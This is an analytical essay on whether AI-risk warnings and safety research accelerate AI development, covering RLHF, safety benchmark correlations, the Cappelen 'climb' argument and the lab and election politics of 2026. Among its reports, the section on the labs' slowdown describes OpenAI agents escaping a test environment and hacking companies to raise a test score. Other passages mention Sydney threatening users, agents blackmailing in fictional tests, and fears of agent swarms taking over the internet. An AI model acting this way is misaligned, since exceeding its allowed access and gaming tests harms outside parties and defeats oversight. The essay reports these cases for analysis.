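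| Sam Altman said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI | Plausible | Altman did say this, but he is an interested witness |
| Technical people hear the warnings and decide to build AI | Documented, for a few people | Anthropic's founders are the clearest case, but few people who train in AI safety go on to work on capabilities |
| Funders and executives hear the warnings and see an opportunity, or think AI is inevitable | Documented, for a few people | Altman thought AI was inevitable, and Musk and Tallinn invested out of fear; there is no good evidence about ordinary investors |
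| Advances in AI make the warnings seem more relevant | Documented | Polls show a clear jump in 2023, though not a steady rise afterwards |
| The warnings encourage people to follow and discuss new capabilities | Plausible | Forecasters from Epoch AI did go on to found Mechanize, but most people who follow AI don't build it |
| Warnings and capabilities gain and lose status together | Plausible | Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and TED talk came only after major advances, but this shows only the gains |
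| Each side benefits from having the other as an enemy | Unsupported | The post relies on a general claim about memes and gives no example from AI |

The post's author was confident about the individual facts but not that they added up to a useful theory. Four of the seven items concern the effect of warnings on capabilities or the reverse. Only the last, and weakest, describes the kind of conflict Alexander had in mind.

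Several commenters questioned the size of the effect. One agreed that OpenAI had sped up AI and that companies founded out of fear had made coordination harder, but asked whether there were other examples on that scale. Another thought the warnings had mattered at first, but that profit had since become a far stronger motive. If so, the theory describes the start of the race better than its current state.

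The best practical objection to the theory was that it leaves people who fear AI with no good alternative. They could try to discourage investors by calling AI hype, but the commenter thought this was too obviously false to work. Artists had already tried saying that AI was both laughably incompetent and a threat to their jobs, without much success.

### What a loop requires

The two effects form a loop only if both exist. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how strong the loop would be.

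Suppose that one extra unit of building leads to *a* units of warning, and one extra unit of warning leads to *b* units of building. Now something outside the loop, such as a cheaper chip, adds one unit of building. This produces *a* units of warning, which produce *ab* more units of building, which produce more warning, and so on. As long as *ab* is between −1 and 1, the total increase in building is:

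1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

A campaigner may care more about how much building changes when they add one unit of warning themselves. By the same reasoning, that change is *b* / (1 − *ab*). The table uses an assumed value of 0.5 for *a*.

| Effect of warnings on building (*b*) | Outside push on building is multiplied by | Change in building from one extra unit of warning |
|---|---|---|
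| 0.1: warnings encourage it slightly | 1.05 | +0.11 |
| 0.6: warnings encourage it strongly | 1.43 | +0.86 |
| −0.4: warnings bring restraint | 0.83 | −0.33 |

Almost everyone accepts that AI progress spreads the warnings, at least sometimes, so *a* is positive. They disagree about the sign and size of *b*, the effect of the warnings on AI progress. If *b* is 0.1, the loop exists but has little effect. If *b* is negative, AI progress creates some opposition to itself. The loop would grow without limit only if *ab* reached 1, which is far above what the evidence suggests.

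The model treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but both change. The polls suggest that *a* was large in 2023 and smaller afterwards, since people can be surprised by chatbots only once. The value of *b* depends on who hears the warning. In 2015 a single conversation could reach someone who had a fortune and wanted to start a lab. A television interview in 2026 mostly reaches people who will never found an AI company but can vote for a candidate who promises to restrict AI companies. Jain's poll suggests that few of them choose candidates on that basis, which would keep *b* close to zero among voters for now.

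The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that warnings about AI led a small group of people to advance its development before 2021. Laws and campaigns against AI development are the main evidence that the warnings could since have started to slow it.

### Ideologies that welcome replacement

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) has since described a less direct way for warnings to encourage people to build AI. He considers why people might come to believe that AI should replace humanity, or that its doing so would be heroic or inevitable. He calls this belief successionism and thinks it is false and dangerous.

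Kulveit argues that people who build AI have reasons to be uncomfortable. Most of them know the basic case that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad even if nobody dies, and few people want to be on the losing side of history. He expects ideas that relieve this discomfort to spread whether or not they are true. A successful one would let builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

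Successionism does all of this, and many of the ideas it can draw on already exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". Other writers describe humans as cruel and irrational apes, or compare preferring humans over AIs to racism. The founders of Mechanize present full automation as inevitable. Kulveit adds that chatbots could spread these ideas themselves, because a chatbot that persuades its users it is conscious may gain their time, money and loyalty.

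If Kulveit is right, warnings about AI risk can produce successionism, the ideology that opposes them, because an engineer who had never heard of the risk would have no discomfort to relieve. But he says successionism is less common than other ways of relieving the discomfort, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it's better for good people to build AGI first.

Kulveit supports his argument with quotations but offers no data on how many people hold these views or why they adopted them. Moravec wrote long before today's labs existed, so the pressure of working in one can't explain his views, although it might explain why they appeal to people now. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to AGI development. Researchers could test this by asking frontier lab staff and academics the same questions about replacement.

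One commenter objected that a similar essay could explain away belief in AI safety, and that Kulveit should answer his opponents' arguments before diagnosing their motives. Kulveit replied that he shared some of these concerns about how belief in doom spreads and might write about them too. The objection is fair. Matthew Barnett's view that AIs could matter morally, for example, needs an answer on its merits, even if the founder of an automation company would also find it comforting.

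### Forecasts as blueprints

Kulveit also suggested in 2023 that the two camps' shared picture of the future works as a blueprint, because people who read a detailed account of how AGI will arrive may start to build it that way. This has happened with other technologies. For example, Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip companies later used the prediction to set their targets because each expected its rivals to meet it.

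*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, describes an American company that automates its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In one ending the race continues and AI kills everyone, and in the other the Americans slow down in time. The writers said they were trying to predict events, not recommend them.

US Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He had evidently taken in the danger, but the race made him hesitate to act on it. A scenario meant partly to warn against racing can therefore also give readers a clearer picture of their rival.

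That still doesn't make *AI 2027* a blueprint. In January 2025, before it came out, President Trump ordered his government to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, so the scenario can't have inspired that policy. The labs also didn't need it to think of automating AI research, which is the idea behind Good's intelligence explosion. To show that the scenario worked as a blueprint, someone would have to find a company or government that changed its plans after reading it.

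The scaling laws that Dario Amodei and his colleagues published in 2020 gave engineers something to aim for, as Moore's prediction did. They are a much better example of this than *AI 2027*, which mostly described things the labs already wanted to do.

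## When safety research also makes AI more capable

The scaling laws helped companies build larger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Amodei also worked on, made those models useful to ordinary customers, although its developers thought of it as safety research. RLHF is the usual example of safety work that made AI more capable, but whether the example holds depends partly on what counts as safety work and what counts as capability.

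### Why the line is hard to draw

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that "aligned" and "capable" are terms for describing AI systems and are poorly suited to classifying research. People can compare two models by how much they can do or how closely they behave as their makers intended. Classifying the research behind them is much harder because nobody knows in advance what a discovery will be useful for. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern everything on Earth.

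Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky, who expects alignment to be extremely hard, thinks most existing safety research is useless or harmful, while more optimistic people welcome the same work. Ngo thinks most machine-learning research is neither safety nor capabilities research, since a better system for reading X-rays, for example, does little to bring AGI closer.

Ngo would classify research by its aims and methods instead. He asks whether it targets a system's average performance or its worst behaviour, and whether it tries to make something work or to understand how the model works internally. His clearest case of alignment research is explaining the internal causes of rare, dangerous behaviour, and his clearest case of capabilities research is making models bigger. RLHF falls between them. People can classify a paper this way as soon as it comes out, but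 the classification doesn't tell them what effects the paper will have. Ngo places abstract work on how intelligent agents reason firmly at the alignment end, yet Soares's institute was secretive about its work of this kind because it might have advanced capabilities.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, goes further in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), writing that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities", which become more valuable as people use AI for more important jobs. Barak still thinks the market won't supply safety in time. Airlines have always wanted to avoid crashes, yet the death rate per kilometre flown took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, and AI is changing much faster than aircraft did.

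If safety is a capability, the technical-overlap claim is true by definition, so we can't use it to judge whether safety research brings dangerous AI closer. Safety research might enable AI to do things it couldn't do before, as a stronger engine makes a car faster. Or it might lead more people to pay for what AI can already do, as better brakes attract more buyers without making the car faster on a straight road.

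### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. Given a question, it may reply with a list of similar questions, because web pages often contain such lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model of this kind, into one called InstructGPT that did what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

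1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model gave several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

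The reward model turns a difference between two scores into a prediction about people. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then:

Probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

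In the third step, the language model tries to maximise its score minus a penalty:

*r*(answer) − *β* × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability after step 1)

The penalty grows as the model drifts from what it learned in the first step, and the constant *β* sets how quickly. Without the penalty, the model could find strange text that people dislike but the reward model scores highly. The reinforcement-learning algorithm came from OpenAI's general research on training AI, so capabilities work helped safety work here too.

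Paul Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on it. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human judgements from the start instead of simulated ones. The first versions trained simulated robots and AIs that played Atari games. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards the harder problem of supervising an AI whose work people can't easily judge. He hoped other AIs could help people do this, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. Most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, and he wanted to show that it wasn't.

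Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would.

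RLHF did not make the model a hundred times more capable, and it lowered the model's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of the original training removed most of it. GPT-3 could already answer one question about a piece of code roughly half the time, and InstructGPT did so more reliably. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often in tasks such as summarising a document. Its obedience could be harmful, though, because when users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

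### How much RLHF hastened ChatGPT

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well, that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would only have led to a more sudden jump in capabilities later. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

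Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. After debating what "AI investment" included, they found they disagreed less than they had thought. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka by eight to sixteen. On Habryka's figures, RLHF would account for at least four to eight of those weeks. Some critics think the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic sped up the industry by a few years, which is far more than either estimate.

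The evidence in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doesn't settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI released two similar models in 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and Christiano saw only modest differences between them. One commenter thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and had a convenient chat window. Another had tried conversing with the earlier model and found ChatGPT clearly better. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, but people were responding to the chat window, the price and the training at once.

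Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as one commenter guessed, its behavior showed that the alternatives were not good enough to sell. Tests of average quality would miss this because they don't measure a chatbot's worst behavior, which is what a large company worries about most. But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and Microsoft kept it running after limiting the length of conversations.

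Another commenter argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that he was to blame for the acceleration if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research makes things happen sooner. Having RLHF early gave safety researchers a head start and companies a product, so judging the work requires comparing the sizes of those effects. This is a fair answer, but it means that the case for RLHF rests on how much it has helped later safety research, which is even harder to estimate than the weeks.

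### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

Researchers have also tried to measure the overlap across many models at once. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, began with 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put each test on a common scale and combined the results into one capability score per model:

Capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

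Here *z*₁ is the model's standardised result on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible. For 26 chat models, the combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

They then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. They scored every test so that higher meant safer.

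| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, a task from research on supervising strong AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
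| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinions back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests largely measured general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary for LessWrong by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), advises safety researchers to work on problems that bigger models won't fix and leave the others to capabilities researchers.

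One reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and have had more safety training, so the correlations may reflect when companies built the models. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the last correlation in the table could change sign. Choosing different models could also change the results. A co-author of the study replied that correlations were only a starting point and that people should keep rechecking them.

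Later studies mostly support the finding that the overlap depends on the test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had more in common with capability tests than with each other. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, the more capable models did worse. In one popular bias test, a model reads about a man and a woman who go to the gym and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model can miss it through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. Refusing harmful requests was an exception. Models that refused more of them also refused more harmless ones, and refusal had much less to do with capability.

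AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, show a similar mixture. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more scientific and general knowledge completed more of the tasks in a customer-service test (a correlation of 0.60), but were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behavior). It also showed that small samples can easily mislead, since two safety tests seemed to conflict across seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but had a correlation of 0.02 across 18. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether agents choose dangerous tools when they could avoid them, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

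No single number can describe the overlap, because safety is several different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the tests least correlated with capability were also only weakly correlated with one another, except for three that all measure resistance to jailbreaks.

All these studies compare finished models. They show that capabilities research improves some safety scores and worsens others, but they can't show that safety research made any model more capable, because that requires looking at particular techniques.

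### Safety techniques that improve the models

Supervising a model's reasoning step by step is a better example of a safety technique that increased capability than RLHF, which mainly made existing abilities easier to use. In "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023), researchers at OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They thought this would make AI safer, because it rewards reasoning that a person can check. The method also gave better answers. A reward model trained on the marks picked a correct solution to 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. Ren and colleagues were referring to such work when they complained that research on supervising advanced AI tends to repackage capabilities research.

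Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has produced smaller gains. Researchers at Anthropic found "induction heads", parts of a model that detect when a phrase has appeared before and predict what followed it last time. In 2022 a team based mostly at Stanford tested a possible replacement for the transformer on the same kind of prediction. Their design did badly at first, so they changed it, and a version that kept a little of the transformer slightly outperformed a transformer of the same size. Anthropic's research gave the team a useful test, but the team designed the new model itself because it wanted faster models.

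Another group found parts of a model whose activity differed between true and false statements. They roughly doubled the model's score on TruthfulQA by adjusting those parts as it answered, without teaching it anything new. A company could use this method to make a model more honest or simply more accurate. Barak doubts that interpretability will be reliable enough to control models, because he expects their inner workings to be too messy for simple explanations. He thinks interpretability can still help diagnose problems and give researchers ideas.

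AI also does some safety research, and this work can serve both safety and capabilities. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise ChatGPT's answers, and the model found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. The same critic could catch a misbehaving model or provide cleaner data for training the next one. Safety researchers also use language models to grade other models. Desai and colleagues found that tests graded this way tended to agree with each other whether or not they measured the same thing, so the grader may be distorting some of the results.

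Barak expects AI to speed up both safety and capabilities research. He doubts there will be a period when AI can do expert safety research but nobody has yet deployed powerful agents, so he thinks companies can't plan to solve safety first and release products afterwards. He thinks they should always devote a fixed and fairly large share of their computing power to safety.

There is stronger evidence that safety research increases demand for AI than that it increases capability. RLHF reached far more customers than any interpretability result, although it slightly lowered some test scores. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of projects that serve both aims, tells capabilities researchers that alignment work "can enable the launch of products". Safety work that at first increases only demand can also increase capability a few years later, because companies spend revenue from products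 on larger models.

### The argument that safety makes the disaster worse

If safety measures keep AI acceptable to customers and governments, they may allow it to become more powerful before something goes badly wrong. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne develop this into an argument against safety measures. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would then fall from higher up.

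Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen, where "serious" means that it kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the world can expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument does not apply to all precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

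Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. AI could help with safety, but it might only keep pace with the danger, in which case a single failure would be enough to cause a disaster.

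Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think the same weaknesses would affect these safeguards, and that some damage, such as deaths, cannot be undone. They concede that a measure can both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab if she fell.

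A third reply is that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but the police should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but answer that AI's future is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that an early attack might lead the town to protect itself. Making AI seem safe might also attract funding and make the final disaster happen sooner.

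This reply can be pushed further than they allow. An early AI disaster helps only if it leads people to stop or change course. Let *c* be the chance that it stops the development of dangerous AI for good. Let *q* be the risk of extinction if development continues without the safety measure, and *q*′ the risk with it. Even if the early disaster is certain without the measure, its 10,000 deaths are tiny beside eight billion, so the measure is worth having when:

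*q*′ < (1 − *c*) × *q*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early disaster has a 20% chance of stopping AI (*c*), and that the risk of extinction without the measure is 50% if AI continues (*q*). The measure is then worthwhile if it brings the risk of extinction below 40%. If an early disaster had a 90% chance of stopping AI, the measure would have to bring the risk below 5%. If extinction is certain with or without the measure unless people stop AI, which is close to what Cappelen and colleagues assume, the measure is always harmful.

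Past accidents don't establish a clear value for *c*. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly but helped stall reactor construction in the United States. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies and led to stricter drug testing, but pharmaceutical companies kept developing new drugs. Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote that a mild first failure might not end the climbing. They find hopes of this kind somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer.

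The third premise is also much more plausible for some safety measures than for others. RLHF is like the climber's chalk because it made AI easier to sell, whereas a cap on computing power or a ban on training larger models would limit how capable AI becomes. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their conclusion might justify bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware, similar to those Yudkowsky and Aguirre already want.

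## Where the two communities oppose each other

A ban on training larger models would bring safety advocates into open conflict with the frontier labs. In 2022, Scott Alexander argued against such a conflict on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thought that pressure would hurt the most careful companies first, that safety research needed the labs' goodwill, and that China would continue regardless.

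### Alexander's reasons, four years later

Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those "most capable of feeling shame", which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, like Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, and said he had made up the dates.

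Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2026, but the pressure came from the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to refuse those uses too.

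Pressure over safety instead led the heads of AI labs to support a slowdown. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of rival labs agreed with him the same day (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Anthropic has not lost its place to less careful companies either. Dave Karpf, a frequent critic of tech executives' manifestos, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that it was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Perhaps safety campaigners have never pressed hard enough to make a lab lose its lead.

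Alexander worried about losing the goodwill of both the labs and AI researchers in general. The labs, which paid for safety teams and gave them the latest models, might stop doing so. The researchers, who were neutral or friendly towards safety, might come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Since then, safety advocates have demanded a worldwide halt and protested outside Anthropic's office, yet more than a thousand lab employees have signed a letter about slowing AI down, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Evidently some advocates can attack the labs without others losing access. But that access is still mostly at the labs' discretion, so evaluators who depend on it have a reason to soften their criticism.

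The argument about China has become stronger. In Alexander's hypothetical, China reached superintelligence in 2048, eight years after OpenAI. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American labs are now rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded really hard to reach, but when policy researchers asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point. So far the American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be much less than a treaty.

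### Two statements

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement, which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but contained no request to stop any activity.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". People who want superintelligence someday, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, can sign it without contradicting themselves. By the end of the month it had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

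The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex first. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In 2022 Alexander had imagined a similar coalition of anti-tech conservatives, trade unions and civil libertarians.

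Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but their chief executives did not. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says he personally invited the chief executive of every US frontier lab and none accepted. Someone at a leading AI company also told Tegmark that he wanted to sign but feared it would hurt his career.

Tegmark concludes that the safety community has split. One camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, and wants its own company or country to build it first and carefully. The other camp thinks nobody should race to build it. Both camps could sign the 2023 statement, so it hid their disagreement.

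It is unclear how big each camp is. In a poll on a forum for effective altruists, 39% of 39 voters wanted AGI never built or paused immediately, another 21% wanted a pause if some threshold was reached, and only 5% wanted to speed up a safe American lab. One critic replied that no large donors or heads of major organisations had voted, and that most of the movement's money and influence was in the camp that would build AGI. Coefficient Giving's past support for OpenAI and Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic are some evidence for the critic's view.

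### The campaign for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A frontier lab uses many thousands. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such a ban. These proposals are hard to read as advertising for the labs, whatever effect similar warnings had on recruitment ten years earlier.

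By September 2026 the campaign had reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz suggests that calling for restraint may have been the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, demands for a ban made milder rules more attractive to the labs, though the labs also had other reasons to want them.

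### State laws and election money

AI labs have disagreed about regulation for years. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, while Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed a later California bill, Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in 2025. It requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. That same year, some members of Congress tried to block state AI regulation without passing a federal law to replace it, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed them.

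The dispute then moved to the 2026 elections, where two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, faced each other.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Fast development and lighter regulation | Safety rules, with states free to act until there are adequate federal safeguards |
| Known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity | Anthropic, which gave $20 million |
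| Size | Raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, with its affiliates | Had over $50 million in hand in April 2026 |

The left-hand column draws on NOTUS. WYSU (2026) gives Anthropic's reason for its gift, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives the size of Public First's nonprofit arm. The nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors, so the sources of most of its money aren't public. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the other side's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

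The most expensive fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Fortune (2026) reports that groups favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent much to elect. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules.

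Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The LessWrong post on toxoplasma claimed that each side gains from having the other as an enemy but gave no example from AI. His case may be one, since advertisements attacking a little-known assemblyman drew attention to his cause, but it is an awkward example because more than two-thirds of the money was on his side.

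Both networks had good records in the primaries. Of 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 had won by the time CNBC counted, though many probably would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the AI groups were changing tactics before November amid a bipartisan backlash. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his analysis, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

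Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Molly White calculates that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending in competitive races went to losing candidates (2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). These results don't show that voters punished candidates over AI. In July, Axios judged that nobody was clearly winning or losing on that issue alone (2026, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*).

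The two sides spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat each other's candidates, which they would have had little reason to do if they secretly wanted the same thing. But both sides had frontier lab money, so the contest was as much between two groups of AI builders as between safety and capabilities.

### The labs ask to slow down

The labs asked for limits on themselves in the second half of 2026. In June, Anthropic had become the first to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures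 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

The letter says that competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. Altman used the same race argument in 2015 to justify starting a lab, and in 2026 his company helped shape the wording of the letter, which uses it to argue for regulation to slow development.

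Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which AI's capabilities improve, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, and that democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits and try to bring in authoritarian countries.

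Amodei also explained why he had not supported the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's advice to save the pause for the last stage rests on similar reasoning. People who wanted a pause in 2023 could answer that three more years of preparation, for treaties and monitoring as well as research, would be useful now.

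Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis agreed the same day. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, which is roughly what Karpf had warned against twelve days earlier. Karpf thought that Amodei might well be sincere, but that the public should still not trust the industry to set its own pace.

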